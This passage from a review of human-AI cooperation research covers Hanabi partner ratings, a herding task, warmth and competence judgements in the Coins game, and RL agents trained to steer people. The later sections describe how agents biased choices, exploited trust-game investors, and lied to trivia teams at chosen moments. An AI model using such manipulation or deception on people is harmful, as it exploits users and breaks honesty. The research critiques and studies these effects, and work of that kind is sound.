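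It is harder to tell whether the larger study reproduced the gap between SmartBot's and Other-Play's ratings. The researchers call the two agents' ratings comparable but also single out Other-Play's as low. A smaller gap would fit the 2021 results, because the new participants were less experienced. Only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

The study also shows that tests with simulated partners can be badly misleading. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers had the agents play with one another. Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with agents trained or written by other methods, and Any-Play, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play, averaged 16.1. The Off-Belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8, and SmartBot 10.4. A developer choosing by these scores would have picked Other-Play or Any-Play, but both scored lower with people than the Off-Belief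 agents did and received low ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of agents had no significant relation to people's ratings of it (r = 0.047) when an agent that moved at random was excluded.

The score a person achieved with an agent was only weakly related to the rating (r = 0.203). Visible mistakes also seemed to matter. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came after a card that the available information showed would not fit. Of the presses that followed a discard, only 13% came after the agent threw away a card that the available information showed was playable. Participants therefore objected to many moves that were not clear mistakes.

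Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in these mistaken discards goes with a 9-point drop in teamwork rating, on a scale that runs to 35. This estimate deserves caution because it extends beyond the data. No agent except the random one made the mistake in more than about half a percent of its turns with other agents. Each agent also has only one value on this measure, so the correlation compares just seven agents, however many people rated them.

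None of the learned agents had trained on recordings of people, because the teams that built such agents had not released them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduces a standard Hanabi test that should make these agents easier to compare, although simulated players again stand in for people.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, added a human partner to the comparison. In their study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers that was derived from human play, and a learned agent that had trained with Piers. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. Participants learned whether each partner had been human or artificial before rating it. That knowledge may partly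 explain the small gap between human partners and Piers, but it less easily explains the large gap between the two artificial agents.

But this learned agent was a weak one to compare with the rule-based agent. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), agents of this type that had trained with rule-based partners did not play well even with copies of themselves, which they had not played with in training. Attig and colleagues report no game scores, so their students may have been rating a bad player.

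### Herding cows with three kinds of partner

*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) isolates one part of a partner's behaviour in a herding task. A participant and an agent move around a walled field in a first-person video game and drive three to five cows into a circle at its centre. A cow stands still until a herder comes within 10 metres and then moves away, so a herder has to get behind it to drive it towards the circle. The pair has to divide the cows between them without speaking.

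All the agents used the same model of human steering to get behind a cow and drive it in. They differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- The rule, which the researchers had derived from watching people, picks the cow at the smallest angle from the herder, as seen from the centre, and leaves it if the partner is closer. If two cows are nearly in line with the circle, the herder goes to the farther one first and collects the other on the way back.
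- The self-play agent learned to choose by herding with other learning agents for 150 million steps. It earned reward for each cow contained and lost twice as much for each one that escaped, with a tiny penalty for every step taken.
- The third agent had the same network, rewards and amount of training, but its training partner was the rule. It thus had indirect exposure to human habits, much like the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with imitation models in Overcooked.

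Of 71 students, 62 completed usable sessions. Of these, 22 played with the rule, 20 with the self-play agent and 20 with the agent trained beside the rule. Each student played 24 rounds with one kind of agent, and the researchers discarded the first six as practice.

They then measured how closely each herder resembled people who had played the same rounds in human pairs. For choices, they recorded which cow a herder was driving at each moment and compared the sequence with those of 21 people, using dynamic time warping, a method that stretches and compresses two sequences to line them up. Their score is

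overlap = 1 − *D* / (*L*₁ × *L*₂),

where *D* is the remaining distance and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the sequences. For routes, they marked the parts of the field that people in human pairs had often crossed and measured how much of a herder's path lay there. On both measures, 1 is the most human-like.

The rule-based agent was the most human-like. Its route score was 0.069 higher than the score of the agent trained beside it and 0.118 higher than the self-play agent's, and the difference between the two learned agents was also significant. With five cows, the agents ranked in the same order on their choices, with the rule-based agent ahead by 0.029 and 0.060. With three or four cows, the differences were smaller, and the learned agents did not differ significantly from each other.

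The rule-based agent was almost certain to win, because the researchers built its rule to reproduce how people choose cows in this game and then scored the agents by how much they resembled people playing it. The comparison between the two learned agents is more informative, since neither had copied a person directly. It suggests that practising with a human-like partner makes an agent somewhat more human-like. But the researchers used only the two best networks from each kind of training, so another run might give a different result. The formula for choices is also flawed, because the product of the lengths grows faster than the distance can, so longer rounds tend to score as more human-like whatever the herders choose.

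Bin Kamruddin and colleagues had predicted that people would behave most typically with the rule-based partner and least typically with the self-play agent. But across all rounds, the type of partner had no significant effect on people's choices (p = .181) or routes (p = .373). The only exception was that, with five cows, people working with the rule-based partner made more typical choices than people working with the agent trained alongside it. Those working with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group. The researchers suggest that participants may have left the decisions to a partner they saw as capable, but call this speculative.

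The study had about 20 students per group, so it could have missed small effects. The researchers acknowledge that the shared steering model may also have hidden larger ones, because every agent approached its chosen cow in a familiar way.

The researchers asked participants to finish as quickly as possible and had selected the learned agents by their completion times in training, but they did not report completion times for the mixed teams. They also did not report participants' opinions of their partners. The study therefore does not show that people herded better with the rule-based partner or liked it more.

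### Does predictability explain both results?

SmartBot's predictability may explain the Hanabi result. A hint is useful only if the partner can work out why the other player gave it, and SmartBot's hints followed conventions that experienced players already knew. Novices had fewer expectations for Other-Play to violate, which would explain why they minded it less. The 2021 participants also said they understood SmartBot better and found it more reliable.

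The ratings in Attig and colleagues are consistent with this account but don't settle it. On the item about predictability, people and Piers both averaged 3.7 and the learned agent averaged 2.3. But the two agents differed by about as much on the whole scale, so students may have formed a general dislike of the learned agent and applied it to every question. For the learned agent, scores on the scale also correlated about as strongly with perceived competence (0.67) as with how transparent, understandable and predictable the agent seemed (0.62).

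A predictable partner need not be repetitive. In the 2025 Hanabi study, people tended to prefer agents that used a wider variety of moves (r = 0.301, again across only seven agents). A partner that discards on every turn is perfectly predictable but no help. Players seem to want moves whose purpose they can follow, a quality roboticists call legibility.

Nobody measured whether participants in the herding task could tell which cow their partner would choose next, so how predictable the partners were remains a guess. A partner can behave unlike most people and still be easy to predict, for example by always choosing the leftmost cow. If the rule-based partner was easier to predict, this barely showed in what participants did.

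A direct test would have to vary predictability while keeping the agent's skill the same. In 2021, Siu and colleagues proposed varying what participants know about their partner and adding a filter that blocks an agent's obvious mistakes. An experiment could combine these changes by teaching half the players Other-Play's conventions before the game and independently assigning half of all players a filtered version of the agent. If the explanation alone made experts like Other-Play as much as SmartBot, this would support the view that they prefer SmartBot for its predictability. If the filter did so, they had mainly been objecting to Other-Play's blunders.

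## Warmth, competence and the choice of partner in the Coins game

In Overcooked and Hanabi both players receive the same reward, so a partner may be clumsy or hard to follow but cannot gain at the other player's expense. In a social dilemma a partner can, and its skill can then work against the person it plays with. Coins is a social dilemma in which two players collect coins and can take each other's. Researchers have used it to vary an agent's skill and selfishness separately and to ask people what they think of the resulting agents.

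According to Susan Fiske and colleagues, people judge others on two dimensions, warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). People tend to see those whose interests match their own as warm and those with high status as competent, and warmth usually counts for more in the overall impression. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), which concerns teams of people and robots, cites findings that people like partners who have both qualities and may avoid or exclude someone who is competent but cold.

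### How people judge AI systems in general

In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) tested whether people also judge AI by its warmth and competence, in nine studies with 3,300 participants. The first three studies had 30 people each. Participants attributed more goals and intentions to AI systems, such as virtual assistants and game-playing programs, than to ordinary tools with similar uses. They felt no more grateful to the AI systems, but they expected to be more polite to them.

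In the next two studies, participants wrote a few sentences about several AI systems, and a program counted the words related to warmth and competence. Competence words made up 10.7% and 11.5% of what they wrote, and warmth words 9.4% and 8.5%, whereas warmth usually comes first in impressions of people.

Another 154 participants rated AI systems on five-point scales. Game-playing programs averaged 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth, while virtual assistants averaged 3.68 and 3.11. The more participants thought a system shared people's interests, the warmer they rated it, and the more independent they thought it, the more competent they rated it. The link between shared interests and warmth is partly due to how shared interests were measured. Participants rated how good the system was for society, which is close to rating whether it is well-intentioned.

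To test for causes, McKee and colleagues gave about 1,800 people short stories about invented AI systems. Some read that a system's designers had rewarded it for helping people with their goals, and others that it was rewarded for pursuing different goals. This changed little: the estimated effect on warmth, by way of perceived shared interests, was 0.09 points on the five-point scale. Whether a system acted on its own or waited for a prompt mattered more, with an estimated effect on competence of 0.23 points. The article's summary of its findings describes this as independence from human oversight, which is too broad, since a system that starts tasks unprompted can still be closely supervised. (A later correction to the article concerns only a label in a figure caption.)

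### How Coins works

Each player in Coins has a colour and moves around a small grid where coins of both colours appear at random. A player picks up a coin by stepping onto it.

| Coin picked up | Points for the player who takes it | Points for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own colour | +1 | 0 |
| The other player's colour | +1 | −2 |

In the Coins game, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Suppose a participant plays red, an agent plays blue, and one coin of each colour appears. If each takes their own coin, both get 1 point. If the agent takes both, it gets 2 points and the participant loses 2. If each takes the other's coin, both end up at −1, so both do better if they leave each other's coins alone.

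McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, chose Coins because a player's moves reveal something about both warmth and competence. The coins an agent takes suggest its goals, and how quickly it collects them shows its skill. Participants played one-minute games on an 11-by-11 grid. At the rate the researchers set, about 18 coins appeared in each game.

### Making an agent selfish or clumsy

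The researchers varied the agents' motives through social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use for how much weight people give to others' payoffs relative to their own. It takes the form of an angle *θ*, and the agent learns to maximise

*U* = *r*(self) · cos *θ* + *r*(other) · sin *θ*,

where *r*(self) and *r*(other) are the two players' rewards. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, so the agent is selfish. At 45° both rewards have a weight of about 0.71, which makes the agent prosocial. Taking the other player's coin is then worth 1 to a selfish agent but 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71 to a prosocial one.

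All the agents trained by self-play for 50 million steps, without human data. The selfish agents soon learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid the other player's. Their combined score stayed around zero, as expected if they ignored colour, because half the coins would then add 1 point to the pair's score and the other half would subtract 1. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided the other player's colour and had a much higher combined score.

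To vary skill, McKee and colleagues made a clumsy version of each kind of trained agent by replacing half of its actions, on average, with random ones. This gave them four agents, with a skilled and a clumsy version of both the selfish and the prosocial kind.

### Three studies with 501 people

In the first study, 101 people recruited through Prolific each played 12 games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents a point. After every game they rated the agent on four five-point scales. The researchers averaged "warm" and "well-intentioned" into a warmth score, and "competent" and "intelligent" into a competence score. After every second game, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly, eventually comparing every pair of agents.

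In the second study, the researchers repeated this with 99 new people. They added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

The first two studies measured stated preferences, which participants may adjust to please the researchers. The third study measured a revealed preference. Each of 301 people played one game with one of the four agents, rated it, and then chose whether to play a second paid game with the same agent or alone. Biologists and economists call this partner choice. It resembles the decision whether to use an AI system at all, but it shows only whether someone prefers that agent to no partner.

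Both settings had the intended effects. In the first study, participants rated the prosocial agents 3.52 for warmth on average and the selfish ones 1.75. They rated the skilled agents 3.53 for competence on average and the clumsy ones 3.00. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one. Participants in the other two studies had the same order of preference.

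Participants also reported strong feelings about the agents, which simulated players could not have done. One wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character". Several felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, and one of these participants had tried to hold back. McKee and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier research in which people readily exploited benevolent AI.

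The researchers then compared three ways of predicting preferences: from which agents the participant had met, the participant's scores, and the participant's ratings. The table gives two measures of fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rises with a model's errors and with extra predictors, so lower is better. *R*² is roughly the share of the variation the model accounts for. Figures are comparable only within a column.

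| Prediction based on | Study 1: AIC (*R*²) | Study 2: AIC (*R*²) | Study 3: AIC (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the participant met | 1661.9 (0.362) | 1608.7 (0.403) | 372.5 (0.188) |
| The participant's score | 1697.2 (0.363) | 2049.4 (0.214) | 390.5 (0.101) |
| Ratings of warmth and competence | 1611.2 (0.436) | 1510.4 (0.496) | 356.2 (0.242) |

In every case, ratings were the best predictor of which agent people preferred. The odds ratio for each rating or score is the number by which a one-point rise multiplies the odds of preferring an agent.

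| One more point of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Perceived competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No reliable effect (p = 0.88) |
| Game score, in a separate model | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

In the third study, someone equally likely to choose the agent or play alone would have a predicted chance of about 68% of choosing the agent if they had rated it one point warmer. In the first study, someone with no preference between two agents would have about a 69% chance of preferring one if they had rated it one point warmer, but about a 44% chance if they had rated it one point more competent.

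The odds ratios for score look small only because each one is for a single game point. In the first study, ten more points multiply the odds by about 3.

### Why did competence count against an agent?

The researchers had not expected people to prefer agents that seemed less competent, but the game itself may explain this preference. Under the first study's payoffs, a prosocial agent's skill barely benefits the participant, because it only helps the agent collect its own coins faster. A selfish agent's skill hurts the participant, who loses 2 points each time the agent collects one of the participant's coins. Participants also rated the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones (3.42 against 3.10). McKee and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so that selfishness looked like skill.

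Lost points do not fully explain why more competent agents were less popular in the first two studies, because the effect remained after controlling for the participant's score (p = 0.012 in the first study and p = 0.001 in the second). Competence still had no reliable effect in the third. Warmth remained the strongest of the three predictors throughout. These models express every variable in standard deviations, so their odds ratios for competence (0.85 and 0.80) cannot be compared with the earlier 0.78 and 0.81 to see whether the effect shrank.

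But score is a poor measure of how an agent treated someone. In the first study, a participant who picked up 12 coins and lost 4 to the agent, at two points each, scored 4, the same as a participant who picked up 4 and lost none. The first had a much greedier partner, but controlling for score treats the two games as equal. Participants also never saw their running score, only the three most recent pick-ups.

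The second study complicates the explanation. It added 2 points to every payoff, so a participant got 0 instead of losing 2 when the agent took their coin, and earned 2 when the agent picked up a coin of its own colour. This made a skilled prosocial agent a valuable partner, yet competence still counted against agents. Score also predicted preferences less well than in the first study, while ratings predicted them better. Participants may have disliked having their coins taken, regardless of the effect on their score.

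The warmth scale may have contributed too. The selfish agents averaged 1.75 on a scale with a minimum of 1, and a participant who had given the clumsy one a 1 could not rate the skilled one lower. Some of the extra dislike of the skilled selfish agent might then show up in the analysis as dislike of competence.

A better test would estimate the effect of competence separately for selfish and prosocial agents, whereas the published models estimate a single effect for both. If the game is responsible, competence should reduce people's preference for selfish agents and either increase or not affect their preference for prosocial ones. The participants' written descriptions suggest that they did not dislike competence as such. In the second and third studies, they described agents they found more competent in slightly more positive words, though the link was only just significant.

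### Competence in other games and teams

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, provide some evidence that people object to a partner who catches targets before they can, even when this doesn't lower their pay. Their 287 participants caught moving targets together with rule-based agents. The aim was a high team score, and everyone was paid a flat $5. Each participant played with two of five agents and chose between them, once with few targets on the screen and once with many.

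One agent ignored what the person was doing and went for the best targets. When targets were scarce, it had the highest team score, and participants rated it just as competent as two of the more considerate agents. But they chose it in only 20% of the comparisons that included it. Participants were less likely to choose agents that caught targets the participant was already chasing, and agents whose scores differed greatly from their own, especially if the agent was ahead. In Coins, too, a skilled selfish agent gets ahead by taking coins the participant was after, so participants may have disliked being outscored as well as losing those coins. Neither player's score alone had much effect on the choice, which is similar to what Siu and colleagues found in Hanabi.

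Competence usually helps when partners share a goal and need each other's skill. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) tested this with human partners in *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation*. Their 279 participants talked in pairs by video for three minutes, rated each other, and decided whom they wanted as a partner. Some chose partners for a task in which their interests coincided and skill was decisive, and others for a task in which a partner could exploit them. Perceived warmth and competence both made people more likely to be chosen, but competence predicted choices better for the first task and warmth for the second. Coins resembles the second task, which helps explain why warmth mattered so much in Coins.

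The same holds for AI teammates. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, ran one study with videos of imagined AI teammates and another in which a person secretly played the AI. Warmth and competence both made people more receptive to the new teammate, and competence was particularly important for accepting it and using its knowledge. *Multiple Reputations*, a review of research on how people choose whom to cooperate with, reports that a partner's competence generally makes others more willing to cooperate. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, for example, good hunters are sought-after campmates. The negative effect of competence in Coins is therefore probably due more to that game than to people's attitude to capable machines.

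### Does warmth cause the preference?

Because McKee and colleagues chose the agents' settings and assigned agents at random, they could show that a prosocial reward makes people like an agent more. It is harder to establish whether it does so by making the agent seem warm. Losing four coins may lead a participant both to conclude that the agent is cold and to decide to play alone, without the conclusion causing the decision.

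In the third study, participants rated the agent immediately before choosing whether to play with it again, which adds to the difficulty. Someone who has just called an agent ill-intentioned may want to act consistently, or may have put the feeling into words only because they were asked. Having half the participants choose before rating would show how much the order matters.

Ratings and preferences come from the same person, in the same mood, within moments of each other, so they should agree better with each other than with the score, which the participant never saw. This makes the ratings' advantage over score less impressive than it looks. The study by Mayer and colleagues has the same weakness. Participants' ratings predicted 81–84% of their choices, while objective measures such as scores and lost targets predicted 62%. These results show that the score leaves out much of what people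 care about, but a fuller record of the agent's behaviour might predict their choices better than score does.

In the last of the nine studies from 2023, McKee and colleagues had 1,040 people play two rounds of a token game with agents trained to have different social value orientations. Both players started each round with 10 tokens and decided how many to send to the other, who received five times that number. If both sent everything, each ended the round with 50 tokens, and if neither sent any, each kept 10. Participants read a description of the agent's aims before playing, and they gave higher warmth ratings to agents whose aims were closer to their own. Playing the two rounds made this difference in ratings considerably larger.

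People who rated the agent as warmer also sent it more tokens, with an odds ratio of 1.16 per point in the first round and 1.39 in the second. Participants gave the first-round ratings after submitting their transfers, although the article presents those ratings as predicting the transfers. Sending more tokens may have led people to rate the agent as warmer. By the second rating, participants had also seen how many tokens the agent sent them.

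In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) randomly varied the warmth and competence of an AI or human partner in a description that 400 Americans read before making any decisions. Participants then divided 10 tokens between themselves and the partner. The experimenters tripled the tokens they sent, and the partner could return any amount. Participants sent an average of 6.31 tokens to a warm partner and 4.16 to a cold one, and 5.56 to a competent partner and 4.89 to an incompetent one. Describing the partner as cold lowered trust in an AI agent more than trust in a person.

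The descriptions caused these differences, but they gave people information about the partner's goals as well as an impression of it. The warm partner was described as a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant, and the cold one as an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. People who expected the opponent to keep the money had reason to send it less, whatever they felt about it. The effect of the skill rating did not differ significantly between warm and cold partners (p = .80). This is more surprising than the result for warmth, because if people dislike skill in a selfish partner, a high rating should have reduced trust in the cold ones. With about 50 people in each combination of conditions, the study could have missed a modest difference. It is also unclear what participants took skill to mean in this game, since the partner only decides how much to give back.

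Another limitation of Coins is that participants spent one minute with an agent before rating it, and no more than three minutes with any agent before the final rating. Ratings of the same agent were fairly consistent from game to game, but the whole session lasted under half an hour. By contrast, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks. Each team solved problems in a weekly chat with an AI teammate built on a language model. In nine teams the AI questioned ideas the group had agreed on too quickly, and in eight it encouraged quiet members to contribute.

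Students rated the encouraging AI teammate as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". The teams that had it at first rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did, but later rated it higher. Nixon and colleagues did not measure warmth or competence directly, and they changed both versions of the teammate after the first week. They also cannot tell whether the encouragement caused this change, because the teams that found their AI teammate least helpful improved the most (*r* = .64) and may have grown closer by putting up with it.

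## Agents trained to steer people's choices

The agents in Coins affected how people felt and behaved, but only as a side effect of collecting coins. An agent can also earn its reward directly from what a person does. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained such agents and tested them on 660 people in three tasks. In two tasks, the agent controlled what the participant could win or what appeared on the screen, and in the third it was a co-player.

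### Training against a model of people

The method has two stages. The researchers started from records of people doing each task with no agent steering them. They collected these records themselves for two of the tasks and took them from an earlier study for the bandit task described below. They then fitted an imitation model, here a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of events so far, to predict each person's next choice. The fitting minimises

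*L* = −Σ log *π*(*a*),

where *π*(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the action the person actually took, and the sum runs over all people and trials. The models were tiny, with between 3 and 10 units according to the study's *Supplementary Information*.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the imitation model and trained an RL agent against it, rewarding the agent when the model did what the researchers wanted. The researchers then tested the agent on new people. In two of the tasks, the imitation model kept running during this test. It no longer made choices, but it tracked the participant's choices and updated its summary, which the agent used to pick its next move. The agent could therefore respond to each person differently, even though neither network was still learning.

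Flaws in an imitation model are more of a problem when an agent learns to steer the model's choices than when it practices with the model as a partner, as in Overcooked. Reinforcement learning will find whatever changes the model's choices most, including strategies that work only because the model predicts people's behavior incorrectly.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

The first task was a two-armed bandit. Participants chose between two squares 100 times, and a smiley face meant they had won a cent. Before each choice, the agent decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, and it was trained to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

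Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the imitation model to existing records of 484 people and tested the agent on 157 new participants. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards (p < 0.001).

Simulated games show how the agent steered choosers toward a target square. It rewarded the target until the chooser settled there, and then placed rewards on the other square while the chooser was unlikely to pick it, which the researchers call "burning" rewards. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the chooser there and saved rewards for later. One simulated chooser tended to try the other square, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. The agent put a reward on the other square just after each such visit.

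How well these tactics work depends on the chooser. The researchers trained a second agent against Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and mostly picks the higher one. This agent achieved a bias of only 58.1% against the model of people. The agent trained on the model of people did no better against Q-learning, at 55.2%. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which introduced the task, had found much the same in simulation with reward schedules fixed in advance. A schedule optimised for the kind of chooser it was tested on produced a 64% bias, while one optimised for a different kind produced 53%, slightly less than a schedule designed by intuition (55%). Training an agent against Q-learning would therefore have prepared it poorly for steering people.

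### More mistakes from the same stimuli

In the second task, participants saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for the common shape and not press it for the rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The agent controlled only when the rare shapes would appear, and it received no information about the participant's responses.

The researchers fitted the imitation model to 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 people who then saw the agent's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order (p < 0.001). The agent had moved the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the recordings made more errors. It also kept them spread out, since a cluster would have made people more alert.

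The effect is small, and some of it could come from differences in who signed up, because the researchers recorded the random-order group first instead of assigning people to the two orders at the same time. They also dropped everyone with 32 or more errors from both groups. If the agent's order led some people to reach that limit, the published difference is too small.

### A trust game with two objectives

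The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant, as investor, receives 20 units and sends any part of them to the agent, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the agent returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it receives. Each unit is worth a cent to the participant.

To fit the imitation model, the researchers recorded 232 people investing with a trustee that made random repayments. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. A selfish trustee therefore has to give some money back to attract more investment, but has no reason to return anything in the last round.

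Dezfouli and colleagues trained two agents against this model. MAX's reward each round was the amount it kept. FAIR received no reward until the end, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings.

MAX started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to draw them in. With 209 new participants, MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee or FAIR.

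FAIR faced a different calculation. If the participant invests *x* units and gets *r* back, the participant ends the round with 20 − *x* + *r* and the agent with 3*x* − *r*. These are equal when

*r* = 2*x* − 10.

If the participant invests 10, a repayment of 10 leaves both players with 20. If the participant invests 20, a repayment of 30 leaves both with 30. If the participant invests less than 5, they end up ahead even if the agent repays nothing. FAIR therefore made generous repayments at first to raise investments, and later repaid in proportion to the amount invested. With 155 participants, FAIR produced a smaller gap in earnings than either MAX or the random trustee (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

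Using the same recordings and the same imitation model, the researchers trained one agent that exploited people's trust and another that shared the proceeds. They changed only the reward. This makes it hard to restrict the method without losing its benign uses, such as later work in which researchers used imitation models to train a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. It also means that someone inspecting the imitation model could not tell what it was for.

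FAIR was fair only in the sense the researchers chose. Its reward depended on the gap between the two players' earnings and not on their total, so 15 units each would have scored as well as 30 each. Participants' investments rose over the rounds, but this was a by-product of how people respond to generosity. Like MAX, FAIR steered people without telling them, and the researchers did not ask participants which trustee they would have preferred.

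### How well the simulations predicted people

| Task | People recorded | New people tested | Result with the imitation model | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 76.4% target choices | 70% target choices |
| Rare shapes | 770 | 139 | No error count given | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game, MAX | 232 | 209 | Slightly better for the agent's aim | Earned more than FAIR or a random trustee |
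| Trust game, FAIR | 232 | 155 | Slightly better for the agent's aim | Smaller gap than MAX or a random trustee |

In the bandit task, the effect on new participants was 20 points above chance, about three-quarters of the 26.4 points found in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from the recorded ones. Another possible reason, which they discuss as a general limit of the method, is that the agent pushes people into situations that the recordings barely cover. For example, a trustee that repays at random will seldom be generous for several rounds and then stop, so the model was trained on little data about how people react to that.

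A model fitted to 1,000 simulated Q-learners predicted a bias of 73.8%, and the agent achieved 73.4% against Q-learning itself. The result nearly matched the prediction when the chooser was simple and the population didn't change. Neither condition held with people, so the Q-learning test doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

The imitation models were good enough to find tactics that worked, though they somewhat overestimated how well those tactics would work. Simulation did better here than in Hanabi, where it led to the wrong choice of partners, but this was also an easier test. A rough model of people is enough when an agent only has to beat 50%, but choosing between two agents with nearly equal effects would require a much more accurate one.

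One way to check a model that predicts people's choices is to stop updating it and compare its predictions with what new people do once the trained agent is in place. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a check across 11,774 decisions, in which people read explanations from trained language models and judged whether something came from a human or an AI. It compares the predicted and actual share of "human" answers for each of eight combinations of training method and correct answer. A model could pass by getting these averages right while being wrong about individuals, which is a problem for an agent that relies on individual predictions to react to each person.

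### Does steering need a learned agent?

A rule written by hand did as well as the RL agent in the bandit task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the rule, which was entered in a competition that Dan and Loewenstein had announced with the task. The rule was based on the idea that people like regularity. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the participant tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. The rule gave the other square its rewards when people were firmly committed to the target, or at the end.

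The 262 people who played under this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the RL agent's 70%, although the two never ran side by side. The rule beat every other entry in a competition with 3,521 participants. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) gives first place to a schedule computed from a psychological model called CATIE, which it says beat intuition. This can be true only among schedules fixed in advance, because the hand-written rule, which reacted to each participant's choices, scored about five points higher than the leading fixed schedule.

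RL therefore wasn't necessary for steering people this strongly, but it offers a procedure that doesn't require a good idea about human psychology first. Dezfouli and colleagues applied that procedure to three quite different tasks.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also looked at how steering affected people's winnings. Under their rule, participants won about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28, and the rest won 24.6. The loss is a few cents, and people who explore more may differ in other ways. Still, the result shows that people can try to win money, be free to choose either option every time, and gain nothing from paying attention.

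In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four units to people's choices in the bandit and rare-shape tasks, so that they could see what changed under an adversarial RL agent. In the bandit task, people's response to winning stayed about the same, but the preference they settled into after unrewarded choices of one option shifted from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds (from a probability of about 44% to 75%). This fits the tactic of rewarding people only occasionally, which works if they learn to tolerate losing.

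George and colleagues classed 36% of people as resistant and report that a person's baseline predicts how susceptible they are (*r* = −0.60). They propose using this to find users at risk and to detect hidden steering from records of behaviour. However, the correlation may partly reflect measurement noise. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, as the units of their estimate suggest, people whose baseline was measured as too low by chance will tend to show a large rise.

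### Misleading a team, and helping a partner

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a group task that involved conversation. Seventy-five students, in teams of three, answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, every student divided influence points among the three students and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right.

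For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it planned when to lie, using a model of how the students' trust would change. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team's most accurate member if that answer was wrong. The researchers compared two models of trust, a formula from psychology based on counts of past successes and failures and a neural network fitted to data.

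The assistant with the neural network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The one with the formula did not reliably lower the scores of its 12 teams (p = 0.12). The difference between the two was significant (p < 0.05), so the model of people learned from data again did more harm. But no team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, and none had one that lied at random, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by the timing of the wrong answers from the harm done by their number.

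As the rounds went on, the students gave fewer points to the answers of the assistant with the neural network, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The students learned the correct answer after every round, an advantage that people outside a trivia game often lack.

Participants in the tasks of Dezfouli and colleagues did not know that an agent was trying to steer them. They also had little reason to look for one, since they could earn at most 50 cents in bonuses in the bandit task and none in the rare-shape task. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a statement by CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. The statement also called for governance of such systems. A next experiment could warn half the participants about the agent's aim, or raise the stakes, to measure how much of the 70% remains.

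Steering can also help the person being steered. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went back to Overcooked and trained an agent directly on recorded games between people, without building an imitation model. Dezfouli and colleagues had considered this alternative but preferred their own method, partly because it lets researchers run the agent against the model and see how the agent behaves.

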